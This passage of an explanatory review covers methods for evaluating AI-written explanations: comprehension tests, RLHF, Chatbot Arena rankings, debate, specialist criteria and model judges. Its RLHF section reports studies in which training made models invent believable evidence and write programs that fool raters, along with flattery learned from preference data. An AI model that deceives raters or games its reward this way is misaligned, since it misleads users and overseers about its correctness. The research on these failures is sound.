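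The viewers may have been right about clarity. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer had designed the videos to be equally easy to follow, and the viewers may have followed them equally well. Their ratings were unreliable only as a measure of whether they had learned any physics.

### Tests instead of ratings

Researchers can test what people can do after reading an explanation instead of relying on their feelings about it. Comprehension questions are the simplest method, but the results depend on who writes them. If the writer bases them on the explanation itself, readers can get full marks for learning something false. The viewers of the false video, for example, would have done well on a question about what happens when a ball runs out of force.

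The answer key therefore has to come from someone who knows the subject and preferably hasn't seen the explanations. In the Harvard study, the person who wrote the tests worked only from a list of learning objectives. Testing readers also saves specialists' time, because one test can serve for any number of explanations of the same topic. However, a test can't detect a false claim that none of its questions cover. For example, a test about how a drug works would miss a wrong statement about the dose.

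Transfer problems test whether readers can apply an explanation to a new case, and their results can reverse those of a simpler test. In the study by Hinds and colleagues, novices who followed beginners' instructions did better at the original wiring task, but those who followed experts' abstract instructions did better at a different task in the same field. Researchers therefore have to decide whether readers need to complete a particular task or learn about the subject.

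Tests need more people than ratings do because a rater can compare two explanations of the same thing, but a reader who has learned from the first is no longer a novice when reading the second. Researchers can give the explanations to separate groups or, as at Harvard, have everyone try both methods on different topics. With separate groups, researchers need about 175 readers per explanation for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. Immediate tests also don't measure how much readers will remember a month later.

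### Decisions with and without an explanation

For someone who has to act on a model's advice, the most relevant test of an explanation is whether it leads to better decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 university students ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 suggested an answer to each question, and the researchers chose the questions so that six of its answers were right and four were wrong. They divided the students into four groups of 20.

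| What students saw | Correct answers | Agreed when the AI was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Own rating of understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% | not reported |
| Answer and AI explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% | 4.40 |
| Answer and expert explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% | 3.85 |
| Answer and AI's probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% | 3.26 |

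The AI's explanations raised students' accuracy by 24 percentage points compared with its answers alone. About 16 of these points came from students accepting more of its correct answers and 8 from correcting more of its mistakes. If the explanations had only made the AI more persuasive, students would have corrected fewer mistakes. But even the students who saw explanations left more than half of the mistakes uncorrected.

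The study doesn't show that a model explains logic better than an expert. ChatGPT-5 had instructions to comment on each of the four answer options, which may have helped students consider the alternatives. The expert explanations came from an earlier study, which had condensed those for correct answers to at most two sentences. Cohen and colleagues also report identical test statistics for accuracy and corrected mistakes, so one of the two is probably a copying error.

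The AI's accuracy of 60% was artificially low. If students accepted correct answers and fixed wrong ones at the same rates with a better model, they would outperform it only if it was right less than about 81% of the time. With a model that was right 95% of the time, they would score about 87%, so they would do better to accept every answer. People might adjust to a more accurate model, but an explanation that improves decisions with a weak model may not improve them with a strong one.

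The other task used visual puzzles, in which people work out which pattern of shapes completes a grid. A hundred students were divided into five groups. The group without AI solved 24.6% of the puzzles. The other four groups saw the AI's answer, either alone or with an explanation, a heat map or probabilities. They solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among the four groups. Students who read explanations by Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 37.5% among those who saw probabilities from a different model, though the differences between groups fell just short of significance (p = 0.055).

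In a smaller study with similar puzzles, 27 students answered each one three times. They were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation or heat map. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer, but it rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 with the explanation or heat map.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal problems better than visual puzzles, where readers have to translate the words back into shapes. But the tasks also used different models, and the explanations may have differed in quality.

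Within each task, the format with the highest average ratings for understanding, clarity and trust also had the highest accuracy, although its lead in accuracy on the puzzles could be chance. Ratings may therefore be good enough for choosing between formats, but they were much less useful for finding out whether an explanation helped at all. Students rated their understanding 4.10 with the AI's explanations of the puzzles and 4.40 with its explanations of the LSAT questions. Compared with the AI's answers alone, the puzzle explanations brought no detectable gain in accuracy, while the LSAT explanations brought a gain of 24 points. The researchers could see this difference only because some students had received no explanation.

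## What happens when ratings are used to train and rank models

When developers train models on ratings or compete for votes in public rankings, a mistake that many raters share can change what the models write.

### From ratings to training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has three steps. First, people rate a model's answers or pick the better of two. Developers then train a second program, the reward model, to predict these judgments, because asking a person about every answer would be too slow. Finally, the original model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

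These steps reward correct answers only to the extent that raters recognise them as correct. In the earlier notation, average approval is $f + (s-f)p$, so training can raise it by making more answers correct or by making incorrect ones more convincing.

The invented model from earlier is correct 60% of the time. With the specialists ($s = 0.95$, $f = 0.20$), a 10-point rise in correctness would raise approval by 7.5 points, and a 10-point rise in false approval would raise it by 4. With the non-specialists ($s = 0.90$, $f = 0.70$), the same changes would raise approval by 2 and 4 points, so making mistakes more convincing would raise approval twice as much as making answers correct more often. Which change training produces also depends on which is easier. When a model can't work out the right answer, sounding right may be the only way to score higher.

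Agreeing with the user can also win approval. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an analysis of Anthropic's preference data in which raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. It also mentions that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

### More approval without more correct answers

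*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured how training affects false approval on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, from the QuALITY dataset, the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (more than 3,000 words) and argue for its choice. In the programming task, from the APPS dataset, it had to write a Python program that passed all the tests for a problem, 34 on average.

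The models were small, 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. They trained one on people's verdicts on arguments about the same kind of question, and the other on votes from the public site Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests. This reward correlated with raters' verdicts almost as closely (0.59) as raters' verdicts did with one another (0.63).

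Raters then judged answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether an answer came from before or after the training.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False approval, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
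| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed, so a developer who relied on approval would have seen progress where there was almost none. Wen and colleagues calculated false approval on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. It rose by 24.1 percentage points on reading with the first reward and by 18.3 points on programming.

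If half of the answers are correct, $s-f$ equals one minus twice the share of wrong verdicts. With the Chatbot Arena reward, where accuracy was close to half, $s-f$ fell from about 0.18 to 0.04, so the verdicts lost most of the little information they had contained about correctness. With the other reading reward, raters ended up doing worse than chance.

The trained models' arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more believable. One question was whether the Belphins, characters in a story, were robots or aliens. Both versions of the model wrongly chose aliens and quoted the story. A rater objected that the first version's quotation didn't support its answer, but accepted the second because it "provides the evidence needed". In the programming task, one program passed all four of a rater's tests, and the rater was certain it was right, but it passed only 26.8% of the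 full set. The trained model's incorrect programs were also harder to read, which left raters more dependent on their own tests.

### Skilled raters with three minutes

The 35 raters for the reading task were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. The ten raters for the programming task were computer science or electronic engineering students with experience in Python. Wen and colleagues trained both groups, paid more for correct verdicts and dropped candidates who did badly or were careless in training, including half of the programmers.

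These raters had the relevant skills but little time. The readers could consult the passage, but they had three minutes per question, and most people would need more than ten to read all of it. A professor of literature would also have struggled to check a quotation in that time. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests, but they didn't have the full set of tests.

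Wen and colleagues did not vary the raters' skill or the time limits. Their study is evidence about what people approve when they can't check properly, but only indirect evidence about what they approve when they don't know the subject.

Carelessness probably doesn't explain the results. Raters used the full three minutes on the reading questions before and after the model was trained, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540). When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, more answers were correct and false approval rose much less.

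### A model that could not read the passage

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the model had not received most of each passage either. The training program cut passages off at 482 tokens, about a tenth of their average length. According to a check with GPT-4o, this left 86% to 88% of the questions without enough information to answer them. The reward model received none of the passage. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model learned to answer with the same letter about 98% of the time.

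They then corrected the version with the Chatbot Arena reward by giving the full passage to both the model and the reward model, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and having the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they withheld the passage again but kept the other changes, the model learned little beyond guessing, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

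*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team, who argue that popular training software often cuts long inputs short and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check long sources. The second argument is reasonable, since many real raters don't check sources, but it doesn't justify withholding the passage from the model that had to answer. Without the passage, that model could do little to increase its reward except sound right. The original experiment is good evidence that training can produce arguments that fool careful people, but it doesn't tell us much about how often ordinary training does so.

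The critique has a gap too, because Chandna and colleagues did not have people judge the new answers. A model that is right 72% of the time might still make mistakes that are harder to notice than before. If false approval rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it had in the original study, the share of all answers that were both wrong and approved would still fall, from about 24% to 20%, because fewer answers would be wrong.

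Chandna and colleagues did not retest the other reading reward or the programming task, where the software had cut about a third of the problem descriptions. Their work with Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, is the closest to a replication. No published study appears to have repeated the human part of the original study with a current model, although papers such as *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026) still cite that study as a demonstration that RLHF can make answers more convincing without making them more accurate.

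### Ranking models by visitors' votes

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They say this has already happened in products trained on feedback from users rather than hired raters. Users also supply the votes for the best-known public ranking, Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena. A visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. By February 2026, Arena had collected more than 5 million votes.

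The ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, which resembles Elo ratings but fits all the votes at once. In August 2024, the site added an adjustment for style, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. With length as the only style feature, the probability that model A beats model B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma z)}}, \qquad z = \frac{L_A-L_B}{L_A+L_B}$$

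Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the models' strengths, $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the lengths of their answers, and $\gamma$ measures how much extra length helps. Dividing by the total length makes the length difference proportional, so answers of 520 and 500 tokens give a $z$ of 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33. The full version has similar terms for headings, bold text and lists.

Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models at the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Li and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers may also be better, in which case the adjustment removes some credit a model deserves.

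The adjustment doesn't turn votes into a measure of correctness. If two answers have the same length and layout but one is false, the adjustment has no effect, and voters can still prefer the false one for its confident tone or an invented detail. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena left the style adjustment off its search ranking in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026, it corrected for two other biases in votes it had begun to collect during ordinary chats. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation.

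### Do specialists rank the models differently?

In November 2025, Arena introduced an expert ranking and eight rankings by occupational field, including medicine and law. The expert ranking is based on the 5.5% of prompts with the most specific questions and the deepest reasoning. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares it with the general ranking for 139 models, applying the style adjustment to both.

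Some models changed places between the general and expert rankings. Grok 4.1 scored 1465 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1460 in the general ranking, but Grok scored 1440 and Claude 1545 in the expert ranking. By the Elo formula, Claude's expected score against Grok would be 0.49 on general prompts and 0.65 on expert ones. Models that reason at length before answering gained a median of 15 points in the expert ranking, while the others lost 9.

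LMArena attributes the wider gaps to experts' higher standards, but it selects the prompts by their content and doesn't check the voters' credentials. A student with a difficult assignment could write an expert prompt and be unable to tell which answer is right. Some models may also be better at hard questions, which would change the ranking even if the voters were no more expert than usual.

Scale AI, a competitor that sells labelled data, knows more about its voters. Scale Labs took their professions from their résumés and reports that people in different professions prefer different models. But voters aren't specialists on every question they ask, as when a lawyer asks about cooking. Stanford HAI's *MedArena* has clinicians vote on answers to their own questions, and the clinicians significantly preferred Google's Gemini models to GPT-4o and o1. Neither project had specialists and non-specialists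 vote on the same pairs of answers, which is needed to isolate the effect of expertise.

### Tuning a model for votes

A high rank is good publicity, so companies have a reason to tune models for votes. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had customised for human preference. In an April 2025 statement quoted by the blogger Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said that it was changing its rules and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. Willison also quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as later saying that the released version had no such tuning and ranked lower. The case suggests that tuning can raise a model's rank, but it isn't evidence that the tuned version was less accurate.

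Willison also quotes researchers who submitted an open-weight model called Aya Expanse. They complained that the site showed it to voters less often than companies' proprietary models, and that a few companies could test several versions privately. Private tests can inflate a score through luck alone. If a company tests ten equally good versions and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the best score will be about 15 points too high on average. An error that large would matter on Arena's 2026 list of the best models for their price, where only 6 points separated the top three, which scored 1506, 1505 and 1500.

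Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until it collects enough votes after the model's release. The new votes remove the part of the score that came from luck, but not the advantage of having picked the version whose style voters like best. That advantage can put a less accurate model first in the ranking, as in the earlier arithmetic.

### What votes measure well

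Li and colleagues treat style as a legitimate part of what people prefer. Voters ask their own questions, so they know what they wanted to find out, and they may value a clear answer more than a complete one. Mercor, which has a commercial interest because it sells expert-graded evaluations, also describes Arena as useful for comparing preferences, though not for measuring absolute capability. It says many organisations use Arena to find promising models and then test those on professional tasks.

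This is a fair defence of the votes, as long as nobody reports them as a measure of correctness. But a vote records what someone preferred when they read the explanation. Someone who preferred a false explanation of a drug's side effects would probably change their vote after learning it was false.

### Specialist raters and checkable rewards

Developers now base less of their training on general opinion. RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* describes a shift from basic knowledge and chat style in 2022–23 to hard mathematics, coding and reasoning in 2024–26, and then to complete pieces of professional work. A program can often check results in mathematics and coding, so the reward doesn't have to depend on anyone's impression. For work that a program can't check, developers increasingly rely on specialists' criteria, as ByteDance does in *Xpertbench* (2026), a test with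 1,346 professional tasks.

It is harder to tell how much training now depends on specialists, because tests like these show what developers want to measure, not who rated the training data. Ordinary users' preferences still matter to developers, since LMArena reports having run more than 300 tests of unreleased models. Arena no longer relies only on votes. Its ranking of AI agents, launched in June 2026, also counts signals such as whether users download the files an agent produces and how often they have to correct the agent.

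A checkable reward misses any fault that its check doesn't cover. The programming reward in the study by Wen and colleagues was fully automatic but used only the two easiest tests. The model learned to write programs that passed simple tests and failed harder ones. Even a complete check of the final answer can leave the explanation untrained, so training a model to explain well still requires judging the explanation itself. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model only for choosing the right answer to a reading question, it chose correctly more often, but its arguments were generally unconvincing and often left raters unsure.

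## Sources, expert-written criteria and model judges as help or substitutes

Specialists are scarce, so researchers have looked for ways to get judgments of explanations that are of similar quality but take less specialist time. The simplest is to have non-specialists look things up, which probably helped the AI researchers in Cecil and Freedman's study catch more medical errors than the medical professionals did. But someone who doesn't know a subject may not know what to look for, and long sources take time to read. Another method is debate, in which two models do the searching and point out each other's mistakes.

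### Two models arguing in front of a judge

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used reading questions from QuALITY, which Wen and colleagues later used too. Each question had two possible answers. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo, both with access to the story, each argued for one answer over three rounds. The judges saw the question, the answers and the arguments, but not the story. A program marked every quotation that matched the story exactly. In the comparison condition, a single model argued for one answer, which was right half the time.

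People chose the correct answer 60% of the time when they saw only the question, 78% with one adviser and 88% with a debate. The result with a debate was almost as high as the 89% that an earlier study reported for people who could read the story. Model judges chose correctly 48% of the time with only the question, 54% with one adviser and 76% with a debate.

When Khan and colleagues made the arguments more persuasive, model judges became more accurate with debates and less accurate with a single adviser. The single-adviser result fits the findings of Wen and colleagues, whose raters also heard only one side, as people rating ordinary chatbot explanations do.

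Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without the marked quotations, a model could invent a story in which its answer was right. The judges also lacked only access to the text and could understand a quotation once they saw it, whereas a parent might not understand a quotation from a gastroenterology textbook.

Two later studies used questions about science. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19 while GPT-4o argued from cited sources. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) covered ten little-known developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules), with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides from its own knowledge.

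| Study | Before debate | After debate | Before one adviser | After one adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both studies, but much less than it had with the stories. The second study's gain, from 41% to 57.6%, is also less impressive than it looks, because people guessing between two options would average 50%. The percentages imply that about 90 people judged a debate, so 57.6% is not reliably better than chance.

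The results for single advisers are a reason to be cautious about ordinary ratings. In the COVID-19 study, only 49% of people who started with the right answer still had it after the adviser argued against it.

Debates do not remove the influence of style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories. Rewriting one side's speeches with techniques such as jargon, extra length or faulty logic moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one model judge, so ordinary debates may be less vulnerable.

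Debate is less promising for model judges when there is no source text that the debaters have read and the judge hasn't. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found that, in such tasks, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer directly. In the study by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

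Debates are also slow. Each session in the COVID-19 study took about 11 minutes and covered one claim, so debating an explanation with ten claims would take nearly two hours. Debates make more sense for the few claims that raters already dispute.

### Physicians' knowledge as a list of points

Specialists can also write down what a good answer needs and let others check for it. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, uses this approach in medicine. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that the physicians came from 60 countries.

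Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* quotes one worth 7 points, "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections", and one worth −8, "Recommends a double-dose of warfarin after missing a dose". Warfarin is a blood thinner, and too much can cause serious bleeding. An answer's score is the total points for the criteria it meets, divided by the maximum possible total.

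Suppose the good points for the warfarin question add up to 40. An answer that makes all of them but also recommends the double dose scores $(40-8)/40 = 0.80$. A cautious answer that makes only half of them scores 0.50. The first answer is more complete, but a patient would be safer with the second. Researchers who use such scores should therefore report dangerous errors separately.

GPT-4.1 grades whether each criterion is met. On 3,000 examples, *Does the Citation Matter?* found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more (0.707) than physicians agreed with one another (0.681). These figures are macro-F1 scores, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". A grader that always answered "met" would score about 0.44, because physicians considered 77% of the criteria met.

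According to Borgohain and Mariathas, the physicians' verdicts cover only 34 criteria that many conversations share. The verdicts don't show how well GPT-4.1 applies the thousands of other criteria, each written for a single conversation. Those may be easier to apply, since anyone who can read can check whether an answer states that antibiotics don't treat viral infections.

The larger problem is that criteria penalise only errors that someone anticipated. An explanation claiming that ulcerative colitis causes greasy stools would lose no points for it unless a physician had written a criterion covering that error.

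### One criterion, worked through

Most of HealthBench's criteria apply only to particular conversations, so a new question needs new criteria. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) provides criteria for whole tasks, which a model judge can apply to explanations that no specialist has seen. Its seven tasks come from cosmology, psychology and medicine. OpenAI's o3 drafted the criteria from published research, and ten specialists corrected them, leaving about 90% unchanged. The drafts may have been good, or the specialists may have accepted them too readily.

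One task is to predict whether a patient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of its criteria is that sepsis is more likely to progress quickly and be fatal in patients over 65. Suppose a model predicts sepsis for a 78-year-old and gives three reasons: the patient's age raises the risk of rapid and fatal sepsis, the patient's temperature is 39.2°C, and the patient looks distressed.

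The judge first splits the explanation into separate claims and merges any repetitions, so mentioning age twice earns nothing extra. It then gives 0 to any claim that the patient's data don't support, such as the claim about distress if the record doesn't describe the patient's appearance. Next, it matches the remaining claims to criteria and scores each match as complete (1), partial (0.5) or none (0). The claim about age fully matches its criterion and scores 1. The claim about temperature might score 0.5 if its criterion requires several abnormal vital signs. The explanation's score is the average of all three claims' scores, $(1+0.5+0)/3 = 0.5$.

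If the model had written only that age was a factor, the match would probably be partial. If the patient were 37, citing age as a reason for high risk would get no credit.

Because the score is an average, it would rise to 1 if the model deleted everything except the sentence about age. The score measures how much of an explanation is relevant by specialists' standards. It doesn't measure how much of the relevant material the explanation covers, which HealthBench does, so the two methods complement each other. Neither score guarantees that the conclusion is right. Across the seven tasks, T-FIX scores had mostly weak or insignificant correlations with the accuracy of the models' predictions.

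Explanations by models available in January 2026 scored between 0.30 and 0.56 for sepsis, while many scored above 0.8 on identifying emotions in Reddit comments. The evidence that the judge applies the criteria properly is fairly limited. Doctoral students in machine learning, trained by the specialists, checked the judge's work on 35 explanations, and the specialists reviewed 10 to 20 per task. Havaldar and colleagues report that the specialists largely agreed with the judge, though its instructions needed extra revisions for the medical tasks.

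Writing criteria is also hard on the experts. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) spent 12 weeks following a team that was building a chatbot for university teachers. The teaching experts grew tired of repetitive tasks and found it hard to write evaluation criteria because they knew little about how such models work. Non-specialists are not a good replacement, since those in the earlier nutrition study wrote no criteria about safety.

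### GPT-4 beside dietitians and psychologists

A model judge can also choose between answers without any criteria. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, using 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo each answered every question. Ten dietitians judged the diet answers and ten clinical psychologists judged the mental health answers, choosing the better one in each pair and explaining why. GPT-4 did the same for both fields. In a follow-up, ten lay users per field also chose between the answers.

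| Who agreed with whom | Diet | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists with one another | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with specialists | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, with specialists | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 with lay users | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, with lay users | 76% | 76% |

Chance would produce 50% agreement, so 60% is low. GPT-4 agreed more with the lay users than with the specialists. Szymanski and colleagues suspect this is because its developers had trained it mainly on lay people's preferences, but did not test that explanation.

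The written reasons show the difference more clearly. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it suggested a likely diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked such problems and mostly repeated details from the answers. It also tended to treat longer answers as clearer, while specialists worried that too much detail would overwhelm a client.

The percentages are less precise than they look. All eight of GPT-4's figures are multiples of four, as they would be if the researchers compared one verdict per question on 25 questions. In that case, 64% and 80% differ by only four questions. The paper reports a highly significant difference between specialists and lay users (p < 0.0001), which would be hard to get from so few questions. On accuracy, GPT-4 agreed with dietitians 56% of the time and with psychologists 80%, but these figures apparently come from even fewer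 questions, about ten each.

### Model judges in 2026

Model judges newer than GPT-4 often agree with specialists about as well as specialists agree with one another. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts relabelled samples of verdicts from GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-4.1. Agreement between the models and the experts fell within the range of agreement among the experts. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), GPT-5.5 compared pairs of research reports and matched individual experts' choices 68% of the time, while the experts matched one another 58% of the time.

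However, matching experts who barely agree with each other is not strong evidence of being right. The second study also used only ten pairs of reports, and the 95% confidence interval for its 68% figure runs from 54% to 80%.

The pattern that Szymanski and colleagues found may persist in a milder form. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts matched near-experts' overall preferences in 65.0% of 60 comparisons, and those of deep experts, who knew the exact topic, in 57.3% of 75. The two groups judged different questions, and with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance.

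Judges still need to understand the material when they have a correct answer to compare with. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), six medical experts and a model judge used reference answers to decide whether other answers were correct. Their agreement was fairly good, with a kappa of 0.649. When they disagreed, the experts tended to focus on clinically important errors, while the model's judgments depended more on how closely the wording matched the reference.

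A judge can even reach high agreement with human raters while missing every error. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) checked a judge on answers by recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The judge agreed with the researchers on whether an answer described things faithfully for 102 of 105 answers (97%). But it had labelled every answer faithful and missed all three inaccuracies, so its kappa was 0 and its rate of false approval was 100%. As models improve and errors become rarer, judges will more easily reach high agreement without finding errors, and their scores will be easier to misread.

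A judge may also approve a mistake that both it and the model it judges have learned. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 studies, 27 of which used only GPT models as judges. Thirteen of the 49 used no human experts to check the judge, and the other 36 used a median of three.

Agreement in the review also depended on the task, ranging from 0.82 to 0.93 for structured medical documents but from 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. Model judges are still useful for finding suspicious passages, as GPT-5 did in Cecil and Freedman's study, but they are harder to trust when they find nothing wrong.

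### What a proof checker can settle

In mathematics, a program can sometimes replace the judge. Lean is a programming language in which people and models can write proofs for a computer to check. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and axioms by fixed rules. Once the kernel accepts a complete proof, no specialist needs to confirm that the formal statement is true.

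Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what the reader thinks it means. In Lean, for example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so $3-5+5$ equals 5, not 3. A correctly proved theorem that involves subtraction can therefore differ from the one in a textbook.

Even when Lean has checked a proof, someone still has to check the explanation in ordinary language. Suppose Lean accepts a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, and a model explains that this is because every even number is a multiple of four. That mistake is easy to spot, since 6 is even and not a multiple of four. In advanced mathematics, it might take a specialist to notice that the text describes a different argument from the one Lean checked. The specialist has less to check, though, because Lean has already verified the result.

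Tests of ordinary code settle less than a proof does, because they cover only some inputs.

### Who should judge what

These methods work best in combination, with each quality going to the cheapest judge who can assess it.

| Quality | Who judges it |
|---|---|
| Formal proofs, running code, whether cited works exist | Programs |
| Clarity | Novices, using comprehension questions written by a specialist |
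| Correctness | Non-specialists with sources and a model judge look for errors, and a specialist decides |
| Completeness and safety | A model judge applies specialists' criteria, and a specialist checks a sample |
| Usefulness and overall preference | The intended readers |

Specialists should first draft the criteria, then revise them after reading a few explanations, since the dietitians in the earlier study thought of more safety problems after seeing real answers. Programs, the model judge and non-specialists with sources should then check every explanation. Finally, specialists should decide the flagged cases. As suggested earlier for adjudicators, they should record a verdict before reading any objections, and also check a random sample of unflagged explanations without being told which ones were flagged.

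The specialists' verdicts can also help researchers choose cheaper checkers for the next batch. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes comparing how closely a model and non-specialists each match a single expert's labels. If the model is closer, it labels the examples the expert did not label. When errors are rare, researchers should make this comparison separately for faulty and sound explanations, because otherwise a judge that approves everything could appear to match the expert best.

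### What 500 explanations would cost

Suppose researchers want to check 500 medical explanations of a few hundred words each, all in one field, so that a single set of criteria can cover them. Specialists earn $130 an hour and non-specialists who check sources earn $30, as in Cecil and Freedman's study. Novices earn $12, the rate Szymanski and colleagues paid lay users. The times, the $100 for computing and the 100 explanations flagged by the first checks are guesses. The estimate excludes recruitment and the researchers' own time.

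| Step | Paid time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two specialists write and revise criteria | 10 hours | $1,300 |
| Programs and a model judge check all 500 | none | $100 |
| Non-specialists check all 500 against sources, 10 minutes each | 83 hours | $2,500 |
| A specialist checks the 100 flagged explanations, 15 minutes each | 25 hours | $3,250 |
| A specialist checks 100 of the other 400, 15 minutes each | 25 hours | $3,250 |
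| A second specialist rechecks 40 of these 200 | 10 hours | $1,300 |
| Three novices read each explanation, 5 minutes each | 125 hours | $1,500 |
| Total | 278 hours | $13,200 |

Without the novices, the cost is $11,700. Having two specialists check everything would cost $32,500, and having one do so would cost $16,250.

Suppose the specialist confirms errors in 70 of the flagged explanations and finds errors in 5 of the 100 sampled unflagged ones. That suggests about 20 faulty explanations among all 400 unflagged ones, so the estimated total is 90, or 18%, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Researchers who counted only the flagged errors would have reported 14%. Even if the specialist found no errors in the unflagged sample, 2% or 3% of the 400 could still be faulty. The estimate also assumes that the specialist is right, which the second specialist's verdicts can only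 partly test.

The full procedure is worth the money when researchers need to find the faulty explanations, for example to correct them before patients read them. If they want only the overall error rate, a specialist could instead check 200 randomly chosen explanations for $6,500, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

The savings also depend on what specialists charge. The experts in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, most of them computer scientists with doctorates, earned an average of $31 an hour. At that rate, one specialist could check all 500 explanations for $3,875, while the staged procedure would cost $4,770 even without the novices.
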